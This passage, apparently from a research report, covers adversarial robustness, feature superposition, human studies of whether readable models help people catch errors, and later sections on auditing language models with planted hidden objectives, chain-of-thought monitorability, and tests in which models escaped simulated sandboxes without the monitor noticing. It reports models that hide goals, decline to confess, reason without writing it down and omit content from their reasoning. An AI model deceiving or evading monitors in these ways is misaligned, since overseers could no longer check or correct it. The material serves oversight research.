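The fragile classifier in this example takes a plain average and applies a cut-off, so its score contains no interactions. It is fragile because an attacker can push thousands of small, separate effects in the same direction. Limiting interactions therefore does not make a model robust in general, and fragility alone is not evidence that a network has complicated interactions.

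Training for robustness still lowers accuracy substantially on difficult image tasks. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), robust ImageNet models classify 50–84% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 93.58% for the reference model. Under attack with the 4-step limit, they classify 26–64% correctly. Differences in architecture explain part of the gap, but a substantial one remained when the benchmark compared each robust model with an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture.

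Better training methods can improve accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists two robust networks with the same architecture, both with 87.8 million parameters. One correctly classified 75.3% of unaltered images and 38.8% of attacked images, and the other 79.1% and 53.1%. The trade-off between the two kinds of accuracy is still an active research problem, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares its own method with nine others from the previous five years.

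### Measuring an interaction in context

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*, studied attacks by measuring how pairs of inputs interact when part of an image is hidden. They took two image patches, i and j, and a set S of other patches, and replaced the rest of the image with average values. If v(S) is the network's score for an answer when only S is visible, the interaction of the pair in that context is:

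Δv(i, j, S) = v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

Suppose the score is 1 for S alone, 2 with i added, 3 with j added and 6 with both. Separately, i adds 1 point and j adds 2, but together they add 5. The interaction is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. The interaction at context size m is the average over all sets of exactly m other patches:

I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j) = average of Δv(i, j, S) over all S with |S| = m

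Ren and colleagues call m the "order" of the interaction, but m differs from interaction order, which is the largest number of inputs that any one term combines. The table shows both for some simple scores with four yes-or-no inputs. All four inputs are on, and hiding an input switches it off. The last three columns give the interaction between the first two inputs.

| Score | Interaction order | Context size 0 | Context size 1 | Context size 2 |
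|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the four inputs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Product of the first two inputs | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 if all four inputs are on | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 if at least one input is on | 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The last score has an interaction order of 4, even though its inputs interact only in the smallest context. In a model of order 2, such as the product of two inputs, the interaction of a pair is equally strong in contexts of every size. A network whose interactions are strong in small contexts and weak in large ones must therefore contain terms that combine three or more inputs. Reducing large-context interactions is different from moving towards a pairwise model, and it can even require higher-order terms.

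### What attacks disturb

Ren and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of several ImageNet networks. They attacked both versions, adjusting the attacks to have similar effects on the networks' scores. In an ordinary ResNet-18, the attack only slightly weakened interactions between image patches when less than half the image was included as context. With 95% of the image as context, the attack lowered the average interaction from 0.01 to −0.059, so pairs of patches that on average had slightly reinforced each other's support for the correct answer now weakened it.

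One reason may be that a larger context includes more of the attack. The attacker alters the whole image, so a measurement that shows 95% of the image also includes 95% of the alteration. Ren and colleagues make a similar theoretical argument, but it uses a different score from the one in their experiments. The result may therefore depend partly on how much of the attack each measurement includes, not only on the kind of interaction.

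In adversarially trained networks, attacks still weakened large-context interactions, but interactions in small and medium contexts accounted for more of the damage. To explain the difference, Ren and colleagues measured how consistently each pair of patches affected the score. They divided the absolute value of the pair's average interaction across contexts by the average of the absolute values. A pair that contributes +2 in every context has a ratio of 1, and a pair that contributes +2 in half of them and −2 in the rest has a ratio of 0. Adversarially trained networks had higher ratios, especially in small contexts.

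Ren and colleagues interpret a high ratio as a sign that a local pattern points to a specific category. If the patches of a peacock's body consistently support "peacock", an attacker will struggle to combine them into evidence for "bicycle". This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly. They show that adversarial training makes local interactions more consistent, but not that it reduces the number of interactions in the network.

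In another experiment, Ren and colleagues hid random pixels in images that an attack had caused a network to misclassify. In an ordinary ResNet-18, hiding 30% of the pixels restored the correct answer for 44% of these images, while blanking out one square covering a quarter of the image restored it for only 7%. They attribute the recovery to the loss of large-context interactions. But hiding pixels also removes part of the attack, and because they had stopped each attack as soon as it succeeded, a small disturbance might have been enough to undo it.

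### Penalising large-context interactions

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, tested the connection more directly by training networks to avoid large-context interactions. They first found that ordinary networks have strong interactions when less than about 10% or more than about 90% of the other inputs are present, and weak ones in between. They attribute the weak ones to the variety of medium-sized contexts, whose training signals tend to cancel out. With 12 inputs, for example, each pair has 252 possible contexts of size 5, but only one of size 0 and one of size 10.

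To discourage large-context interactions, the training program takes the network's class scores for a random 70% of the input, multiplies them by 1/0.7 (about 1.43), and subtracts them from the scores for the full input. It then converts the differences into probabilities and penalises the network unless they are equal for all classes.

For example, suppose the full input puts class A 3 points ahead of class B. If the partial input gives A a lead of 2.1, the difference is 3 − 1.43 × 2.1 = 0, and there is no penalty. An additive score behaves this way on average if hidden inputs add nothing, because 70% of the inputs provide 70% of the lead. If the partial input gives A a lead of only 0.7, the difference is 2 points, which corresponds to a probability of 88% for A. The network then incurs a penalty because much of its confidence depends on nearly all the inputs being present together.

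The penalty is strongest for contexts containing about 70% of the inputs, but it also affects interactions in smaller contexts. Deng and colleagues confirmed that it mainly suppressed the large-context interactions they had targeted. They then attacked small networks trained on two tabular datasets, one of census records and one of television broadcast features for recognising commercials. The table shows the networks' accuracy under attack.

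| Training | Census, 5 layers | Census, 8 layers | Commercials, 5 layers | Commercials, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large contexts penalised | 42.40% | 44.65% | 29.76% | 28.86% |
| Ordinary | 38.22% | 39.33% | 27.01% | 25.92% |
| Medium contexts encouraged | 15.93% | 18.10% | 23.70% | 22.55% |
| Biased towards large contexts | 7.31% | 2.02% | 22.00% | 20.58% |

Penalising large contexts raised accuracy under attack in all four comparisons, by about 3 to 5 percentage points, which supports the idea that large-context interactions contribute to fragility. But in both tasks, every network was still less accurate under attack than a program that always gives the more common of the two possible answers, which would be right at least half the time. The comparison also leaves out adversarially trained networks, so it doesn't show whether the penalty is a useful alternative to adversarial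 training.

On images, the penalty made networks fit their training data less closely. The table gives results for VGG-16 on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs. The losses come from the 2025 paper, and the accuracies come from an earlier version of it, Deng, Ren and colleagues' *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021).

| Training | Training loss | Gap between training and test loss | Test accuracy |
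|---|---|---|---|
| Large contexts penalised | 0.226 | 1.75 | 55.60% |
| Ordinary | 0.006 | 2.98 | 56.16% |
| Small contexts penalised | 0.011 | 3.35 | 55.36% |

Adding the gap to the training loss gives a test loss of about 2.0 with large contexts penalised and 3.0 with ordinary training. Since the two networks were about equally accurate, the improvement is probably mostly because the penalised network was less confident when it made mistakes. Across six combinations of network and image dataset in the 2021 paper, the penalty changed test accuracy by between −1.6 and +2.7 percentage points. By this measure, the penalty reduced capability only slightly, and sometimes not at all.

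Penalising large contexts also made the networks less able to use the overall structure of an image, which test accuracy doesn't show. Deng and colleagues hid either patches scattered at random, which breaks up the layout, or patches around the edge, which leaves the central object intact. Networks biased towards large contexts did much better when only the edge was hidden. Networks with large contexts penalised did about as well with scattered patches hidden as with the edge hidden, and sometimes better, so they seemed to rely mainly on local clues. BagNet has a similar weakness by design, and it won't show up on a benchmark that rewards local clues.

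### Clearer gradients

The best-known evidence that robust networks are easier to read comes from pictures of their gradients. A gradient shows how much a small change to each pixel would affect the loss. Tsipras and colleagues found that plotted gradients looked like noise for ordinary networks but followed edges and other recognisable features for adversarially trained ones. When they allowed much larger changes to the images than in training, attacks on robust networks often produced images that looked like the wrong class, while attacks on ordinary networks produced noisy versions of the original.

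Tsipras and colleagues suggest that this happens because adversarial training trains a network to ignore changes that people also ignore. They describe these experiments as only exploratory. The pictures show which pixels matter near one image, but not how the network combines them. A clear outline of a dog could come from a network that simply adds up local clues or from one that needs all of them at once. Ren and colleagues argue that robust networks mostly learn local shapes, rather than the shapes of whole objects as is commonly thought.

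### Do robust networks have less feature overlap?

Another possible explanation involves superposition, where a network represents more features (such as fur or a wheel) than it has units by using overlapping directions in its hidden state. Because of this overlap, many small disturbances can add up. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and an attacker raises each of them by 0.2, the target appears to rise by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.

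*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested this in toy networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In one comparison, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

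Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real network, because the true list of features is unknown. Gorton and Lewis therefore trained sparse autoencoders, the kind of network that AnyBottle uses to find features, on versions of ResNet-18 with different degrees of robustness. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and could not think of another explanation. They acknowledge that the measure is indirect and that superposition may be only one of several causes of fragility.

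Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that robust networks drop the features that attackers can easily manipulate. In a toy dataset with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak ones in every setting. However, the set-up made this outcome likely, because the weak features never exceeded 0.2, while the attacker's limit was around 1, by a rough calculation from the published settings. An attack could therefore easily overwhelm any weak feature. If real networks behave the same way, part of the gain in readability comes from representing fewer features, which would also help explain the loss of accuracy.

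Real networks do not always follow this pattern. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimated the number of features a layer uses by measuring how evenly its activity is spread across a sparse autoencoder's features. Four equally active features count as four, but if one of them accounts for nearly all the activity, the total is close to one. Adversarial training as much as doubled this count on tasks with two classes, but reduced it by up to 60% on tasks with ten. In a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs, the count fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones.

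Bereska and colleagues conclude that training for robustness adds features to networks with spare capacity and removes them from networks with little to spare. This makes it harder to argue that robust networks are easier to interpret because their internal representations are simpler. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that these studies used different measures and found different trends. According to the survey, it is still unclear whether developers can reduce the overlap between features in a network of fixed size while also making it more robust and maintaining its performance.

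Even a clear reduction in overlap would not show that a network has fewer interactions. A network could give every feature its own unit and still apply a rule that needs ten of those features at once. Less overlap would help an auditor identify the features that such a rule uses, but the auditor would still have to find the rule.

### Evidence from language models

There is little evidence on any of these effects in language models. Deng and colleagues found the same pattern of strong small-context and large-context interactions in BERT and three similar models that classify sentences, but they did not apply their penalty to these models or attack them. Bereska and colleagues counted features in Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter language model, but did not train it adversarially, and they leave models with billions of parameters to future work. None of these studies trained a language model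 to resist attacks and then measured whether its interactions had changed.

Overlap between features may also help explain why training a language model to write insecure code can make it misbehave elsewhere. In work described in the survey, Minegishi and colleagues propose that strengthening one feature also strengthens others that overlap with it. When they removed the half of the training examples closest to toxic features, the number of misaligned answers from a model with 2 billion parameters fell from 87 to 57. Filtering the examples with a language model as judge worked about as well. This suggests a use for measuring overlap, but the work did not involve limiting interactions or training against attacks.

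### What the training does not rule out

Like dropout, adversarial training and the penalty on large contexts affect only what a network tends to learn, so they don't limit its interaction order. If a hidden rule needs ten conditions that never occur together in training, it never fires there and adds nothing to the penalty. Adversarial training checks only small changes to the training examples, and a trigger made of ten specific words or a visible sticker can be far outside that range.

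The usual measure of robustness depends on the attack, so it is not a guarantee either. The networks listed in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* were 2 to 6 percentage points less accurate under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, than under a standard 100-step attack. Even a formal proof that a particular decision will not change covers only inputs within the limit, whereas a fixed interaction order holds for every input.

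The evidence on interactions is also narrow. Ren et al. and Deng et al. are overlapping teams led by the same researcher, Quanshi Zhang, and the networks that Deng et al. retrained were small by current standards. None of these experiments tested whether an auditor would catch more errors in a robust network. The researchers judged the gradient pictures themselves, and the work on superposition used numerical measures.

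## Do people catch more errors with these models?

A readable model makes oversight easier only if its readers notice what is wrong with it. In the best-known case where they did, a large research project in the mid-1990s trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One model was a set of readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

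The pattern was real, and *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have turned away asthmatic patients who needed that treatment.

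The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients. But they worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

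Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on records of 14,199 patients from the same project. It had 46 single-input terms and 10 pair terms, and its AUC of 0.857 was slightly higher than that of either unrestricted tree-based model they tried. Its graphs showed the asthma pattern again, along with lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, early and aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. These two findings are better evidence for readable models than the asthma graph, because the team already knew about the asthma pattern.

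Testing the model on more patients would not have exposed the problem. The test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so those with asthma died less often in the test data too, and learning this pattern improved the model's score. In the slides of a talk, Caruana (2022) describes the model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to make treatment decisions. Insurers want to predict what will happen under the usual care, but a hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen without that care, which the records don't show.

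A developer can repair the model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term's graph averages zero over the training patients, so deleting a term does not change their average score. One deletion may not be enough, because an asthmatic patient who also has chronic lung disease would still get a lower score until someone repaired the chronic lung disease term too.

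### Editing the curves by hand

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a program that lets people reshape an additive model's graphs with a mouse. It shows how each edit changes accuracy and which patients are affected, and it records edits so users can undo them. In the pneumonia model, the predicted risk fell sharply after age 100, to about the level of someone 30 years younger. The researchers, advised by a physician on the team, raised it to match the risk for slightly younger patients, which lowered accuracy by only 0.0004. The program also showed that the edit mostly affected women, who tend to live longer.

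Another physician on the team edited a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The predicted risk dipped for temperatures between 103 and 104°F, possibly because doctors delay treatment while they wait to see whether medicine brings the fever down. The physician flattened the dip, fearing that a child with a temperature in that range might die because the model had not flagged the case.

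These experts found and fixed faults, but they belonged to the research team, and nobody measured how many faults they missed or whether patients benefited. Accuracy on old records can't show whether patients benefited, for the same reason it couldn't reveal the asthma problem.

Wang and colleagues also asked seven data scientists to try the program on a model of loan repayment. All seven had seen counterintuitive patterns in their own models and found the program easy to use, but they disagreed about what to fix. Applicants with almost no debt scored lower than those with slightly more. Five participants found this plausible, because people who have rarely borrowed may be less reliable at first. Two of the five raised the score anyway, one of them because they thought a lender should not punish people for having no debt. Another left the pattern alone, and another wanted to ask a finance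 expert. The graph gave them a specific pattern to discuss but no way to determine whether it was an error. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Controlled experiments have been less encouraging. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model, the simplest kind of additive model. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. The model had either two inputs or eight, but the researchers chose apartments for which both versions almost always predicted the same price, so differences in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

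People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions. However, on ordinary apartments they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box followed that model's. Following the model more closely would have helped, since it was more accurate than they were.

The researchers then showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. It lacked an interaction between the two features, although the value of a third bathroom depends on how many bedrooms there are. The weights showed the source of the error, yet participants who saw them corrected the price less than those who saw only the prediction.

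This happened in all four experiments except the third, in which participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. In the fourth, some participants were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. They corrected the price more, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The effect may also be limited to glaring errors. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the weights did not significantly change how far people departed from the model's price.

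The weights did help the researchers, who used them to work out which apartments the model would misprice. The researchers could study the whole model, while participants had to judge one apartment at a time. An auditor who reviews a model before its release is in a position more like that of the researchers.

*Why not both?* (2023) similarly reports that explanations helped participants predict what a model would do but did not significantly improve their ability to detect its wrong predictions.

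### Data scientists and the spike at 38

Professionals can miss errors even when they examine the whole model. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave each of 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether people had high incomes, along with questions designed to bring out six common problems. Six participants used graphs from an additive model, and five used SHAP plots of an unrestricted one. To create one of the problems, the researchers replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which produced a spike in the predictions at 38.

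Only four of the 11 questioned the spike, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as questioning it. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence that they understood the graphs at 5.6 out of 7. One user of the additive model was not sure why age 38 had the largest effect, "but the explanation clearly shows it".

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience in a larger comparison of the two kinds of display. Users of the additive model read the graphs more accurately than SHAP users, and with less mental effort. Some participants saw doctored displays that showed the least important inputs as the most important. Among them, users of the additive model were rightly less confident in the model than SHAP users. But few people in any group voiced suspicions, and about two-thirds of all participants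 leaned towards deploying the model.

*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024), a later experiment with 119 practitioners, added a control group that had no ready-made explanations and had to find or write code to examine an unrestricted model. Participants with ready-made graphs, from either an additive model or SHAP, spent a fifth as long on the task and gave answers that were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools did not help. The researchers conclude that people stop looking once they have an answer that seems good enough, and that a clear graph provides one quickly. The 17% figure combines additive and SHAP displays, so it shows that ready-made displays can make people less thorough, but not that additive graphs are worse than other explanations.

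### Phishing emails and sparrows

The largest of these experiments on concept bottleneck models, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), produced mixed results. In it, 363 people tried to identify fraudulent emails and 342 others tried to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each model had six yes-or-no concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds, and based its prediction on a weighted sum of them. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work alone, to see only the model's answer, to see its concepts as well, or to see concepts that they could edit to update the answer.

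Each person judged ten items without being told whether they were right. The model's answer was correct for eight of the ten, so someone who always followed it would have scored 80%.

| Support | Emails: all items | Birds: all items | Birds: model right | Birds: model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% | About 70% |
| Model's answer only | 81% | 79% | 85% | About 55% |
| Answer and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% | About 50% |
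| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The three approximate figures are calculated from the two columns to their left and the eight-to-two split, and rounding could make them wrong by almost five points.

In the email study, all three kinds of support improved overall accuracy, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. But on emails that the model misjudged, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. Each participant saw two such emails, so that is about one extra error caught for every four people. This barely changed overall accuracy because most of the model's answers were right. The statistical evidence is fairly weak, with a p-value of 0.047, just under the 0.05 threshold.

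The bird study did not repeat this result. People who saw concepts were significantly more accurate than people working alone, but not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the model's answer. The significant gains came from items the model got right. On items it got wrong, people working alone appear to have done best, although none of the differences were significant. A model's wrong answer can mislead people who might otherwise have judged correctly, and showing the concepts did not reliably prevent this.

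Editing concepts seemed to help with the birds but not the emails. With the birds, participants changed 33% of the wrong concept values and 5% of the correct ones. They classified 88% of birds correctly when they had edited at least one concept, compared with 79% when they had edited none. With the emails, they changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the correct ones, and their accuracy was about the same whether or not they had edited anything.

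About a third of the participants who could edit concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them from the bird study, the editing group's accuracy rose from 83% to 86%, significantly above the 79% scored by people who saw only the model's answer. They attribute the rise mainly to better resistance to the model's errors, because accuracy on the items the model got wrong rose from 60% to 65%. But the model got only two items in ten wrong, so this rise added about 1 percentage point to the overall score. A smaller rise on the other eight, from 89% to 91%, added about 1.6 points.

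This comparison is also no longer random, because people chose whether to edit concepts, and those who did may be more careful in general. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole result, since excluding non-editors made no similar difference in the email study. Their argument is reasonable, but careful people may have a bigger advantage with unfamiliar birds than with emails.

In both studies, people who edited concepts were less inclined than those who saw only the answer to agree that the model could outperform a novice. This may not have been better judgement, since the model was 80% accurate in both tasks, which was higher than the accuracy of unaided participants.

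### Doctors and blackjack players

Koh and colleagues had simulated corrections by copying true concept values from a dataset. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when people make the corrections themselves. In one study, 12 people with dermatology expertise examined ten photographs of skin lesions with help from a model that was right about seven of them. Those who edited concepts were 78.6% accurate, compared with 78.0% for those who did not.

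On photographs where the experts made no edits, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, which suggests that they trusted it too much. Where they edited concepts, they agreed with its original answer 65.6% of the time. Furby and colleagues interpret this as a sign that editing helps people adjust their trust to the model's accuracy. But people may also edit concepts because they already doubt the answer.

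The other study involved 104 people, mostly university staff and students, who played blackjack with advice from a model. The model's concepts included the total of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. Showing players these concepts raised their accuracy from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. Letting players edit the concepts brought no significant further gain. Those who edited them agreed with the model more often, 86.7% of the time compared with 77.1%, but were not significantly more accurate, which Furby and colleagues see as a sign of misplaced trust.

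In both studies, people's edits often made the concept values more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's answers. One possible reason is that a small neural network combined the concepts, so the effect of changing one could depend on the others. Bogani and colleagues instead used models in which each concept had a fixed weight. Nobody has compared the two designs on the same task, so it is unclear whether limiting interactions between concepts makes people's corrections more effective.

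Bogani and colleagues point out other weaknesses in the earlier work. The blackjack groups had only 13 people each, and players had to use sliders to change facts that were either true or false. All the doctors could see and edit concepts, so the study can't show whether concepts helped them.

### Why do the results differ?

Whether people catch more errors depends partly on how much they have to read. In the first two apartment experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output and the least accurate on ordinary apartments. Bogani and colleagues deliberately used only six concepts. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) cites research in which people found black boxes just as explainable as interpretable models, possibly because the interpretable ones gave them too much information.

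Real models can be far larger. Caruana and colleagues also built a GA2M with 4,456 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For each of three patients, they showed only the six terms that added most to the patient's risk. This is a sensible way to explain a prediction, but a reviewer who looks only at the largest terms for a few patients could easily miss a harmful term that affects a small group.

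Bogani and colleagues propose that concepts help most when a task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to recognise and people actively use them. Most people have some experience with suspicious emails, so they may see little reason to consult a model's concepts, and they can disagree about whether an email conveys "time pressure". Few people can tell two sparrows apart, but most can see whether a chest is striped, and the researchers chose photographs that clearly showed every concept. Because the tasks differed in both difficulty and the clarity of their concepts, the experiments can't separate the effects of these two factors.

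The apartment experiments support the point about active use. People who had to form their own opinion first corrected the clear model's errors as well as anyone else. Requiring this step is an easy safeguard to add, and unlike the option to edit concepts, it does not depend on users choosing to take part.

Knowledge of the subject also matters. The asthma graph looked wrong to people who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but a graph can't supply that knowledge. Kaur and colleagues' participants showed how easily people can invent a reason for a strange pattern. One found it reasonable that the model predicted higher incomes for widowed people, since they are more likely to inherit.

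All these experiments used small tasks and involved unintended errors, which came from missing interactions, faulty data or wrongly detected concepts. No model had been built or trained to hide anything, and the same displays could fail to expose one that had. For example, the sparrow and email displays showed each concept as a coloured box, blue if the model had detected it and grey if not. If a model had hidden a message in the decimals of its concept values, as in the striped-wing example, participants would have seen the same boxes. To find out whether people can catch that kind of deception, researchers would have to plant hidden rules in readable models and in unrestricted ones, then measure how often reviewers find them.

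## How does this compare with overseeing unrestricted models?

Researchers have already planted secrets in unrestricted language models to test whether auditors can find them. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated graders that score models during training, and to hide this aim when asked about it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data identified the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. The successful teams analysed the model's internal features, but they also searched its training data and probed its behaviour, so the exercise doesn't show how well any one method would have worked alone.

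### Fifty-six models with something to hide

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested the methods separately. They gave each of 56 language models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the models further not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

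With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools used a second model to write many varied prompts, without looking inside the model being tested, and raised the success rate to between 52% and 58%. Tools that examine or alter a model's internal activity helped less. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of model.

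Some tools did well when the researchers tested them separately but did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes neglected a tool, mistook noise for evidence, or had good evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. Participants in the apartment experiments had similar trouble using the model's weights.

Even the best success rates probably overstate how well these methods work, because the agent knew there was something to find in every model. In a real audit, it would also have to avoid raising false alarms about harmless models. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger model might make better use of the same evidence.

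Internal analysis works better when the auditor knows where to look. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes an audit of two models, each with three planted objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. The researchers compared the models' internal features on prompts that did and did not trigger an objective. The features that differed most were active on phrases such as "signature mousse cakes". Suppressing those features eliminated the behaviour, which is strong evidence that the analysis had found its cause. But the auditors already had prompts that triggered each objective, and finding such prompts is usually the hard part.

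None of these audits included a restricted model, so they can't show whether restriction would have made the secrets easier to find. Guide Labs has published Steerling's weights, so researchers could plant the same 14 behaviours in it and run the same test.

### Reading what a model writes

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, often another language model, can check this text for signs of trouble. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called this a promising but possibly fragile opportunity and asked developers to consider how their design decisions affect monitorability. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final answers.

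In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described models' limited control over what their reasoning revealed as reassuring. By December, the outlook was worse. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests leading models before their release, warns that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

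The Chinese news service 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Technology) reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. It also reported that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

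AISI also told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can do. The monitor saw the models' actions but not their reasoning, so the results give some idea of how well monitors would do if written reasoning stopped being informative. One of the models was a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of all its test runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of its runs there ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

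Ordinary progress is part of the cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models with lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, are better at reasoning without writing it down. Some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can give it more control over what it writes. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

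A model that solves a long problem without writing anything has to combine many facts inside the network, where a reader can't see the steps. In principle, limiting how much the network can combine before it produces each word would force the model to write down intermediate results. But none of these studies tested such a limit. It would also have to apply to the whole network, because a stack of simple layers can still carry out a long computation.

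Developers can also try to preserve monitorability without restricting the network. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. The method improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning the team had deliberately made less informative. However, reasoning can be very informative about an answer and still omit the motive behind it. Another option is to have a smaller model reason for longer. OpenAI found that this can match the capability of a larger model that reasons only briefly, and that the smaller model is easier to monitor, but it uses more computation for every answer.

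### Build it in or analyse it later?

The case for designing models to be interpretable begins with the weaknesses of post-hoc methods, which try to explain a model after it has been trained. *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024) compares these methods to reading tea leaves. Adebayo is the chief executive of Guide Labs, which sells the alternative. In one test, popular methods for highlighting the important parts of an image still produced plausible pictures after researchers randomised the network's last layer. In another, sparse autoencoders with random features matched fully trained ones on several standard measures. Adebayo's explanation is that ordinary training lets a network represent the same concept in several ways, so no tool can determine which one matters.

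As evidence for the alternative, Adebayo reports that suppressing the responsible concepts in Steerling reduced harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, a larger effect than fine-tuning on 10,000 labelled examples. This control is useful, but it leaves more than a quarter of the outputs harmful. The result also doesn't show that the named concepts cover everything the model relies on, since Steerling keeps its residual channel. The dessert-brand audit is evidence against the tea-leaves comparison, because suppressing the features the analysis had found stopped the behaviour.

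In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) also want developers to design models for inspection. They propose separate modules, sparse connections and permanent records that link each decision to the parts of the network that produced it. They acknowledge that these constraints "trade off against raw capacity", but hope some designs could avoid losing capability. Their main worry is "explanation theater", in which a convincing but false account satisfies an auditor. To prevent this, they want auditors to alter a component and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

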